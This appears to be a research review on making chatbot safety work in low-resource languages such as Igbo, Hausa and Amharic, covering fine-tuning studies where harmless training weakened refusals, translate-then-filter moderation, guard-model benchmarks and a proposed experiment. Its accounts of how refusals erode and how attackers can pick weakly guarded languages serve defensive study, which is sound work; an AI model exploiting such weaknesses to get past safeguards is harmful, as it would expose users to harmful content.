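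In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data*, Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues (2024) adapted Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Sinhala. For each language, they added 10,000 new word pieces to the model's vocabulary so that it would break words into fewer fragments. They then trained parts of the model on up to 250,000 web documents.

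Training a chatbot on plain text can make it lose the ability to hold a conversation. To restore this ability, Yamaguchi and colleagues blended the retrained chatbot's parameters with the original's and copied back the parts that mark whose turn it is to speak. They report that the resulting model consistently beat the original chatbot on their safety tests in the new languages.

That isn't clear support for the fourth premise, because the tests covered truthfulness and the handling of hateful language, and a model can improve on these simply by understanding the questions better. Yamaguchi and colleagues also didn't add any safety data, so their experiment can't show whether extra text makes such data more effective.

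Training a model on a new language risks weakening its refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages damaged safety even though the examples were harmless. They warn that projects adapting models to African languages could cause the same damage unless they check and repair safety afterwards.

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this on a larger scale in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*. They had Google's Gemini write 1,000 harmless English examples and translate them into eight other languages. They then fine-tuned six small models on one language at a time and measured how often each model complied with 440 harmful prompts, in English and in the language of the examples.

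After training on Portuguese examples, Gemma-3-1B complied with 60 percent of the harmful Portuguese prompts, up from 18 percent. After training on Hindi examples, its compliance in Hindi rose from 17 to 42 percent. But Llama-3.2-1B's compliance in Hindi fell from 23 to 14 percent after the same training. The changes in safety didn't consistently follow changes in the models' scores on a short test of general knowledge.

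For two of the smallest models, compliance rose more in languages with more digital text. The rank correlation was 0.84 for Llama-3.2-1B and 0.70 for Gemma-3-1B, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly. The other four models showed no statistically significant relationship. One possible reason is that a model with poor Irish, the lowest-resource language in the study, can't give many harmful answers in Irish even after its refusals weaken. But native speakers judged 17 percent of the Irish training translations they checked inaccurate, compared with at most 2 percent in any other language. Poor Irish data could account for part of the correlation, since the study covered only nine languages.

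Refusals can also weaken in a language that the added examples don't contain. Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026), in *Lost in Refusal*, trained Tiny Aya Global, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic safety classifier then flagged 17.9 percent of its answers to harmful Korean prompts, up from 5.2 percent before the training. The rise was about as large when they left Korean out of the training. Three native speakers from outside the team, who didn't know which answers came from the trained model, confirmed that it had become less safe, but the rise they found was only about 40 to 75 percent as large as the classifier's.

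In Swahili, which was never in the training data, refusals fell from 51 to about 42 percent of replies to harmful prompts. The classifier flagged barely more replies as harmful than before, so most of the lost refusals must have become replies it did not flag. Those replies may have been irrelevant, or the classifier may have missed the harm, since its labels matched human labels less often in Swahili than in the other three languages.

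These experiments used question-and-answer examples rather than the large amounts of plain text used in pretraining, so they don't show what more pretraining would do. But they do show that a test of the fourth premise has to control the order of training. If researchers add Igbo text to a chatbot that already refuses, the text may improve its comprehension but damage its refusals, and the two effects could cancel out. Adding the text before any safety training avoids this. Mixing refusals into the new data can also help. When Nikkumbh and colleagues added five copies of 47 of the model's own refusals, the Korean rise shrank, but the model also refused more harmless requests.

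### Why better comprehension could lead to more harmful answers

More pretraining text could make a model less safe, even without damaging its refusals, if it led the model to give fewer irrelevant replies. In the low-resource languages, such replies limited the number of harmful answers from Meta's LLaMA-2 chat model, which had a harmful rate of 57.0 percent but a following rate of only 36.8 percent.

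If extra pretraining text raised the model's following rate in these languages to 90.8 percent, its rate in the high-resource ones, without changing the harmful rate, harmful answers per 100 prompts would rise from about 21 (57.0 percent of 36.8) to about 52 (57.0 percent of 90.8). The table compares this hypothetical with two other cases.

| Case | Following rate (%) | Harmful rate (%) | Harmful answers per 100 prompts | Refusals per 100 |
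|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured in the low-resource languages | 36.8 | 57.0 | 21 | 16 |
| Hypothetical, harmful rate unchanged | 90.8 | 57.0 | 52 | 39 |
| Hypothetical, harmful answers unchanged | 90.8 | 23.1 | 21 | 70 |
| Measured in the high-resource languages | 90.8 | 35.6 | 32 | 58 |

To avoid giving more harmful answers than before, the model would have to lower its harmful rate to about 23 percent. It didn't reach that rate even in the high-resource languages. If it became as good in Igbo and Hausa as in English and Spanish, it would give about 32 harmful answers per 100 prompts, up from 21. It would also be far more useful for ordinary questions, which is the main reason for developers to add the text.

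The harmful rate probably wouldn't stay at 57 percent, though. A model that understands more of a request is more likely to notice what is wrong with it, as with the letter from a bank meant to trick pensioners. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages often score too low on the model's internal harmfulness measure to trigger a refusal. If more text in the language raised those scores, refusals the model learned in English might start to work in that language without new safety data.

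More pretraining text could also make a model less safe, because the model may learn to write a language before it connects that language to its English refusals. Lemofouet and colleagues suspected that the untrained model in their Hausa experiment seemed safe only because it couldn't write fluent Hausa. Enough Hausa text to make such a model fluent would remove that protection at once, and nobody knows how soon proper refusals would replace it.

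### An experiment that would test the premise

The fourth premise is about how pretraining text and safety data combine, so an experiment has to vary both. Researchers could train four versions of one base model, with or without extra text in a language such as Icelandic, and with or without Icelandic safety data. The versions without the extra Icelandic text should get the same amount of text in other languages, so that all four get the same amount of training. All four would also get the same English safety data and general conversation training.

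The main measure should be refusal selectivity, which is how much more often the model refuses harmful prompts than harmless ones that closely resemble them. Researchers should also report harmful answers, refusals and irrelevant replies as shares of all prompts, and use a separate test to check whether the extra pretraining text improved the model's comprehension of the language.

The benefit of safety data is the rise in selectivity it produces. The fourth premise predicts a larger benefit in the model that has read more Icelandic. The difference between the two benefits is called the interaction:

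Interaction = (both − text only) − (safety data only − neither)

Each term is the refusal selectivity of one version of the model. The invented figures below show how the competing explanations would differ.

| Explanation | Neither | Safety data only | Text only | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak comprehension stops safety data from working | 5 | 10 | 15 | 60 | 40 |
| The model lacks only refusal examples | 5 | 55 | 10 | 60 | 0 |
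| English refusals carry over once the model understands | 5 | 10 | 55 | 60 | 0 |

In the first row, safety data adds 5 points without the extra text and 45 with it, as expected if the premise is true. In the second, it adds 50 points either way, so collecting more text first would be a waste of time for safety purposes. In the third, the extra text produces nearly all of the improvement. The premise would then be false, because the text wouldn't make Icelandic safety data any more effective, but putting pretraining first would still make sense.

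Real results could be harder to interpret because selectivity cannot exceed 100 points. If the extra text alone raised it to 90, safety data could add at most 10, and the interaction might look negative only because there was little room left to improve. Testing several amounts of text and safety data would help with this problem and would also show whether safety examples do nothing below some minimum level of comprehension.

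The researchers would need many prompts, because the interaction combines the errors of four measurements. With 500 harmful and 500 harmless prompts for each version, chance could shift the interaction by as much as 12 points either way. Differences between training runs would add more error, so the researchers should train each version several times.

Those repeats take a lot of compute if every run pretrains a model from scratch. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models with and without added alignment-related text in pretraining, after the same kind of DPO. Its researchers write that the cost kept them from measuring how much results vary between runs. Training an existing base model on more text takes much less compute. Xu and colleagues' model translated Icelandic well after a billion tokens, which took about 18 hours on 16 graphics processors.

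Icelandic would be a practical place to start, but LLaMA-2 had already been trained on related languages such as English and German, which may have helped it learn Icelandic from so little text. Hausa or Igbo would be a harder test and more relevant to the original claim. Native speakers should check the Hausa or Igbo safety examples before training begins, so that bad translation can't again explain a failure.

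## Where effort should go

Even if the comprehension explanation is right about a model's Amharic, the developer shouldn't necessarily spend its safety budget on Amharic text. FineWeb2, a large collection of web pages, holds about 280,000 documents in Amharic and 428 million in German, according to *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a Meta study of toxic-language detection. To get much more Amharic, someone would have to digitise books, transcribe broadcasts or pay people to write. The developer would then have to run more pretraining and repeat the safety training, and people would go on using the chatbot in the meantime.

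There is a strong case for adding more text even if it does nothing for safety, since a model that understands Amharic can help Amharic speakers with all kinds of tasks. But without new refusal examples, the added text could lead to more harmful answers at first.

### What each option needs and can fix

| Option | What it needs | What it can fix | What it can't fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| More pretraining text | A lot of text, computing power and new safety training afterwards | Weak comprehension and poor writing | Missing refusals, unless English ones carry over |
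| Safety examples in the language | Thousands of harmful and harmless examples, ideally with checks by native speakers | Missing refusals in a language the model understands | Confusion between harmful and harmless requests that comes from not understanding them |
| Small calibration set | A few dozen labelled prompts, thousands more in well-resourced languages, and access to the model's activations | A harm signal that is present but too weak to trigger refusals | A missing harm signal |
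| Safety data in related languages | A related language that the model handles well | Missing refusals, if the model connects the two languages | Harms specific to the language's speakers |
| Translation and an English filter | A good translator running on every prompt | Harmful requests reaching the chatbot, however little it understands | Poor answers to harmless requests, and harm that the translation loses |

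Many companies build products on a model they can reach only through an online service. They can't add pretraining text or read the model's activations, and not every service lets them fine-tune. Translation with a filter is often the only one of these options they can use.

Filters can also use data from related languages. *CREST* (2025) sorts 100 languages into groups of similar ones, picks one or two well-resourced languages from each group, and trains a filter on safety data translated into those 13 languages. Choosing well-resourced languages makes sense, because in RefusEU even a closely related language helped little when the model handled that language poorly.

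### Translating prompts for an English filter

A developer can put a translator and a filter in front of the chatbot. The translator turns an Igbo prompt into English, the filter labels the English version harmful or harmless, and only prompts labeled harmless reach the chatbot. This check doesn't depend on how well the chatbot understands Igbo, so the method is attractive when comprehension is the problem.

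*Translate, then Detect* compared this approach with filters that read the original language, using online posts and comments that people had labelled toxic or harmless. The best combination of translator and English filter beat the best general filter for the original language in 13 of 16 languages. That comparison favours translation, which had more combinations to choose from. But translation still won in 12 of the 16 languages when the study used the same multilingual filter with and without it. Translation won in only three of seven languages where a filter already existed for the same kind of posts.

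The benefit was smaller in languages with less web text and in those with worse translations. In their review, Lemofouet and colleagues overstate the study's findings by saying it shows that translation always does better for most low-resource languages. The study tested posts, and results may differ for chatbot prompts.

In one of its experiments, which is relevant to the rival explanation, Llama-3.1-8B judged posts in the original language and then judged its own English translations of them. It was more accurate on the translations in six of the seven lower-resource languages. The translations could contain only what Llama had picked up from the originals, so it had useful information about toxicity that it didn't use when it judged the originals directly. For those six languages, at least, more text isn't the only way to improve its judgement.

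In *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) measured how much worse filters perform when they read African languages directly. They gave each model a set of written rules and a conversation, and asked whether the assistant's replies broke the rules. Language models wrote the conversations based on questions from experts in six African countries, and Google Translate translated them into ten African languages. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for some of the 15 models.

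| Model | Rules and conversation in English | English rules, African-language conversation | Both in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| CultureGuard | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.2 | 77.3 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| DeepSeek-3.1 | 98.4 | 83.1 | 80.6 |

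A perfect translator would restore the English conversations, so the drop from the first column to the second is roughly the most that translation could recover. That drop is 11 to 15 points for gpt-oss-safeguard, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek. Real translators would recover less, especially from text originally written in Igbo, which is probably harder to translate than text translated into Igbo from English. The published scores may also overstate how well the filters work, because Abdullahi and colleagues removed test items with poor translations, keeping all 435 in Swahili but only 98 of 388 in Igbo.

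The researchers dropped an eleventh language, Tumbuka. Its translated conversations averaged 0.4 out of 100 for quality, compared with 98 in Akan. The scoring was automatic, so the scorer may have failed too, not just the translator. A developer would need to check whether the translations were actually bad before relying on this method in Tumbuka.

A long list of supported languages is poor evidence that a filter works in any one of them. Qwen3Guard's developers report coverage of 119 languages, yet its score halved on the African-language conversations. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) notes that the multilingual training data for such filters is mostly machine-translated English. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) compared its own detector with 14 others and found that most of those that did well in English did much worse in low-resource languages. Detectors built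 on GPT and Claude models still did well in those languages, but they tend to block too much.

Machine translators also have problems. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes refused to translate toxic posts. Further training on translation made it refuse less often in every language, but could make toxicity detection worse in the lower-resource ones. Akinode and colleagues avoided commercial language models for their Yoruba translations because these often refused sensitive prompts, and avoided Google Translate because it doesn't reliably keep the accents and dots that distinguish Yoruba words.

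When a prompt does get translated, the translation usually keeps the harmful intent. In an automatic check of the prompts that Nawal and colleagues translated from English, the intent was intact in 94 percent of the Igbo versions, 98 percent of the Swahili and Lao ones, and all of the Haitian Creole ones. A filter needs translation into English, so these figures are only a rough guide.

*Sentra-Guard* (2025), which translates prompts before checking them, reports catching at least 94 percent of attacks, with false alarms on at most 2.1 percent of harmless prompts. It tested English, French, Spanish, Arabic and Hindi, all widely used languages. Suppose an Igbo system did almost as well, with translation preserving the intent of 94 percent of harmful prompts, the filter catching 96 percent of those, and false alarms on 2 percent of harmless prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, then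 out of 100,000 prompts the system would stop about 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,000 harmless ones. It would therefore be better to send flagged prompts to a slower, more careful check than to block them outright.

Lucas and colleagues oppose relying on translation, arguing that it adds cost and delay, destroys cultural context and gives attackers a step to exploit. They also object to making English the language in which systems judge harm. Their point about cost is the weakest, because their figure of up to 5.6 times the usual price for some scripts applies to any chatbot use in those scripts, with or without a filter. The loss of context is more serious, because a filter can't detect a threat or slur that the translator has turned into an innocent phrase.

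A filter also doesn't help people with harmless questions. If the chatbot barely understands Igbo, the developer could have it answer the English translation of the question and then translate the reply back. The chatbot would then use what it learned in English, including what to refuse, but the second translation could introduce more errors.

### Finding out what is wrong first

These remedies fix different faults, so a developer should find out which fault a model has before paying for one. Four tests in this order would do it:

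1. Ask the model to summarise harmful and harmless requests in English. Native speakers should write or check the requests.
2. Test whether its activations separate harmful requests from harmless ones with nearly the same wording, using a classifier trained in that language and trying several layers.
3. Count refusals, harmful answers and irrelevant replies on those same requests.
4. Have native speakers rate its answers to ordinary questions.

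The order of the tests matters because weak comprehension can make every later result unreliable. The last test shows whether the model is useful to ordinary users, and repeating it after a repair shows whether the repair made the model worse.

The table gives made-up results for one model in two invented languages, Norvian and Keldic.

| Test | Norvian | Keldic |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests summarised correctly (%) | 85 | 12 |
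| AUC, harmful against similar harmless requests | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| Harmful requests refused (%) | 35 | 30 |
| Harmful requests answered harmfully (%) | 55 | 10 |
| Harmful requests given irrelevant replies (%) | 10 | 60 |
| Similar harmless requests refused (%) | 5 | 26 |
| Ordinary questions answered usefully (%) | 70 | 8 |

The model understands Norvian and can tell which requests are harmful, but it still answers most of them. Refusal rates on harmful requests alone would not distinguish this problem from the one in the other language. The developer should try a small calibration set, or fine-tune on a few thousand Norvian examples, including many harmless ones, and then repeat the last two tests. If refusal selectivity rises from 30 points to 80 and ordinary answers stay as useful, the developer has no safety reason to wait for more Norvian text.

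In Keldic, the model refuses harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate. Training it on more Keldic refusals would probably raise both rates, because it can't distinguish the two kinds of request. For now, the developer should route Keldic prompts through English, if a translator can handle the language, and warn users that safety in Keldic is poor. Meanwhile, it can collect Keldic text and should rerun all four tests after each round of pretraining. Thousands of Keldic safety examples become worth buying once the summaries and the AUC improve.

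Norvian is also the more urgent case, because the model gives harmful answers to 55 of every 100 harmful requests in Norvian, compared with 10 of every 100 in Keldic. That could change as the model gets better at Keldic.

In a third possible pattern, the model summarises requests well but has an AUC near 0.6. It can identify what the user wants but not what makes the request harmful. Examples that contrast similar requests might help, or the model may lack some local knowledge.

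For a commercial chatbot, a developer should run the tests on the bare model and on the finished product with its filters. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an industry body's brief on weapons and hacking risks, recommends this because either the model or a filter could be failing. It also recommends checking automatic judges separately in each language. In a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, testers translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages, and the automatic judges' ratings differed most from those of human experts in Japanese and Telugu.

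### Harms that depend on local knowledge

In parts of South-East Asia, calling an Asian person a "banana" is an insult meaning that they look Asian but have adopted Western ways. Yong and colleagues use this example in their 2025 survey to show how harm depends on culture. Translating English safety data into Malay wouldn't teach a model this insult, because the English data probably doesn't contain it.

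Gaps in a model's factual knowledge can be more dangerous than gaps in its knowledge of insults. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Inuwa-Dutse in which GPT-OSS-20B, answering in Hausa, presented toxic local products as safe for people. The same model did well on the translated harmful prompts that Neuwinger and colleagues used. But asking whether a product is safe is a reasonable request, and teaching the model to refuse more often wouldn't give the person asking the right answer.

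Neuwinger and colleagues also tested prompts that mention real local groups, institutions and events. Five of seven leading models gave fewer harmful answers to these prompts than to plain translations on one prompt set, and six of seven did on the other. With the rest of the wording held fixed, models gave harmful answers about equally often with local and generic names, but often to different requests. Of the requests that drew a harmful answer from a model in either version, only 40 to 45 percent did so in both. A developer who tests only translations will therefore miss some failures, even if the average failure rate looks reassuring.

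Pretraining text that mentions a product or word often enough can teach a model that the product is poisonous or the word is an insult, but not reliably how to respond when a user brings it up. Safety data made by local people can teach both, but only for the cases they think to include. The review describes LionGuard 2, a filter for Singapore trained on local categories of harm and on Singlish, a local mix of English and other languages. It beat commercial filters across 17 benchmarks, and its developers found that naively translated training data made it worse. That supports using local data over translated data, but nobody seems to have compared local safety data with more pretraining text on the same harms.

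A developer can also put the local knowledge into written rules and give them to the model with the prompt. In *UbuntuGuard*, the rules covered situations in particular African countries, and most general-purpose models scored 94 or higher when both the rules and the conversation were in English. The models needed little local knowledge because the rules supplied it. Scores usually fell further when the rules, and not just the conversation, were in the African language, so it seems better to leave the rules in English. However, GPT-5 wrote these rules, and local experts supplied only the questions they were based on.

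Yong and colleagues propose producing training data from written principles. People who know a culture would write down what counts as harmful there, and a language model would use those principles to criticise and revise its own answers. Each original answer and its revision would form a training pair. The method needs a model that already writes the language well, so it would suit Swahili much better than Twi.

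### What researchers and industry recommend

Lucas and colleagues come closest to saying that pretraining should come first. They cite the reward models that did no better than chance as a reason for developers to build safety in earlier. But they ask for smaller collections of safety material rather than large amounts of general text. These collections would teach a model what counts as abuse and as legitimate discussion in a particular place, starting with about 20 languages, and the affected communities would help define harm.

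Lucas and colleagues credit this approach with reducing harm by 78 to 89 percent. That figure comes from 2024 work on the Aya model, in which Üstün and colleagues applied the method during fine-tuning, so it is better evidence for safety data than for changing pretraining. Lucas and colleagues also acknowledge that their main figures come mostly from Shen and colleagues and need replication.

Lucas and colleagues' own experiment supports the same conclusion. They tested 20 safety filters on 50 English dialects, where translation and script can't explain any gap in accuracy. Accuracy averaged 82.8 percent on standard American English and 67.1 percent on the dialects. After fine-tuning on dialect examples, accuracy reached 97.4 percent and the gap shrank to 0.2 points or less. The filters still missed about 6 percentage points more harmful content in six of the dialects, which Lucas and colleagues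 take as proof that later training can't make up for pretraining. It is more striking that later training removed nearly all of the accuracy gap, but English dialects are an easy case because the filters already understood most of the words.

After auditing Hausa, Swahili and French datasets, Onuoha and colleagues instead recommend paying native speakers to write safety data, especially long conversations and material on self-harm and sexual content. They found no self-harm data for Hausa. The only long conversations in Hausa or Swahili that met their definition of safety data were synthetic and machine-translated. Newer commercial models still fail in long conversations, but Onuoha and colleagues don't claim that the missing data causes those failures.

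More pretraining text wouldn't necessarily fill such gaps. The audit found misinformation data written in Swahili, because researchers had built a dataset around an election, but none written in French, which has far more text. Prompts written by native speakers are also worth collecting whichever explanation is right, since a developer needs them to test a model even if training on them achieves little.

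Onuoha and colleagues criticize *UbuntuGuard* for releasing Hausa rules that fell below its own quality threshold. This is a little unfair, because Abdullahi and colleagues removed the individual test items that scored too low, leaving 278 of 468 in Hausa. They didn't score the training items, so the criticism may still apply to those.

The survey by Yong and colleagues concentrates on reporting. They want developers to publish a model's score in its worst language as well as its average, and to warn users about languages in which they did no safety training. Using scores from *All Languages Matter*, they show that ChatGPT had a higher average than Google's PaLM-2 (85.6 against 82.2 percent harmless answers) but a lower score in its worst language (62.6 against 70.1). Vicuna averaged 69.3 percent but scored 18.4 in Bengali. Onuoha and colleagues also want figures for each language, and Lucas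 and colleagues want each language's attack success rate published beside its rate of refusing harmless requests. Reporting these figures costs much less than pretraining, and without them nobody can tell whether a language is like Norvian or like Keldic.

No testing programme can cover the world's more than 7,000 languages in depth, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests full coverage for a group of priority languages, basic coverage for a second group, and a minimum level of safety plus targeted research for low-resource languages. Tests against deliberate attacks should cover more languages, because an attacker can pick whichever one works. For weapons and hacking, the Forum wants testers to measure how much a model helps someone beyond what they could do without it. By that measure, a strong commercial model that understands most Igbo requests needs attention now, while a small model that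 barely understands Lao poses little risk in that language.
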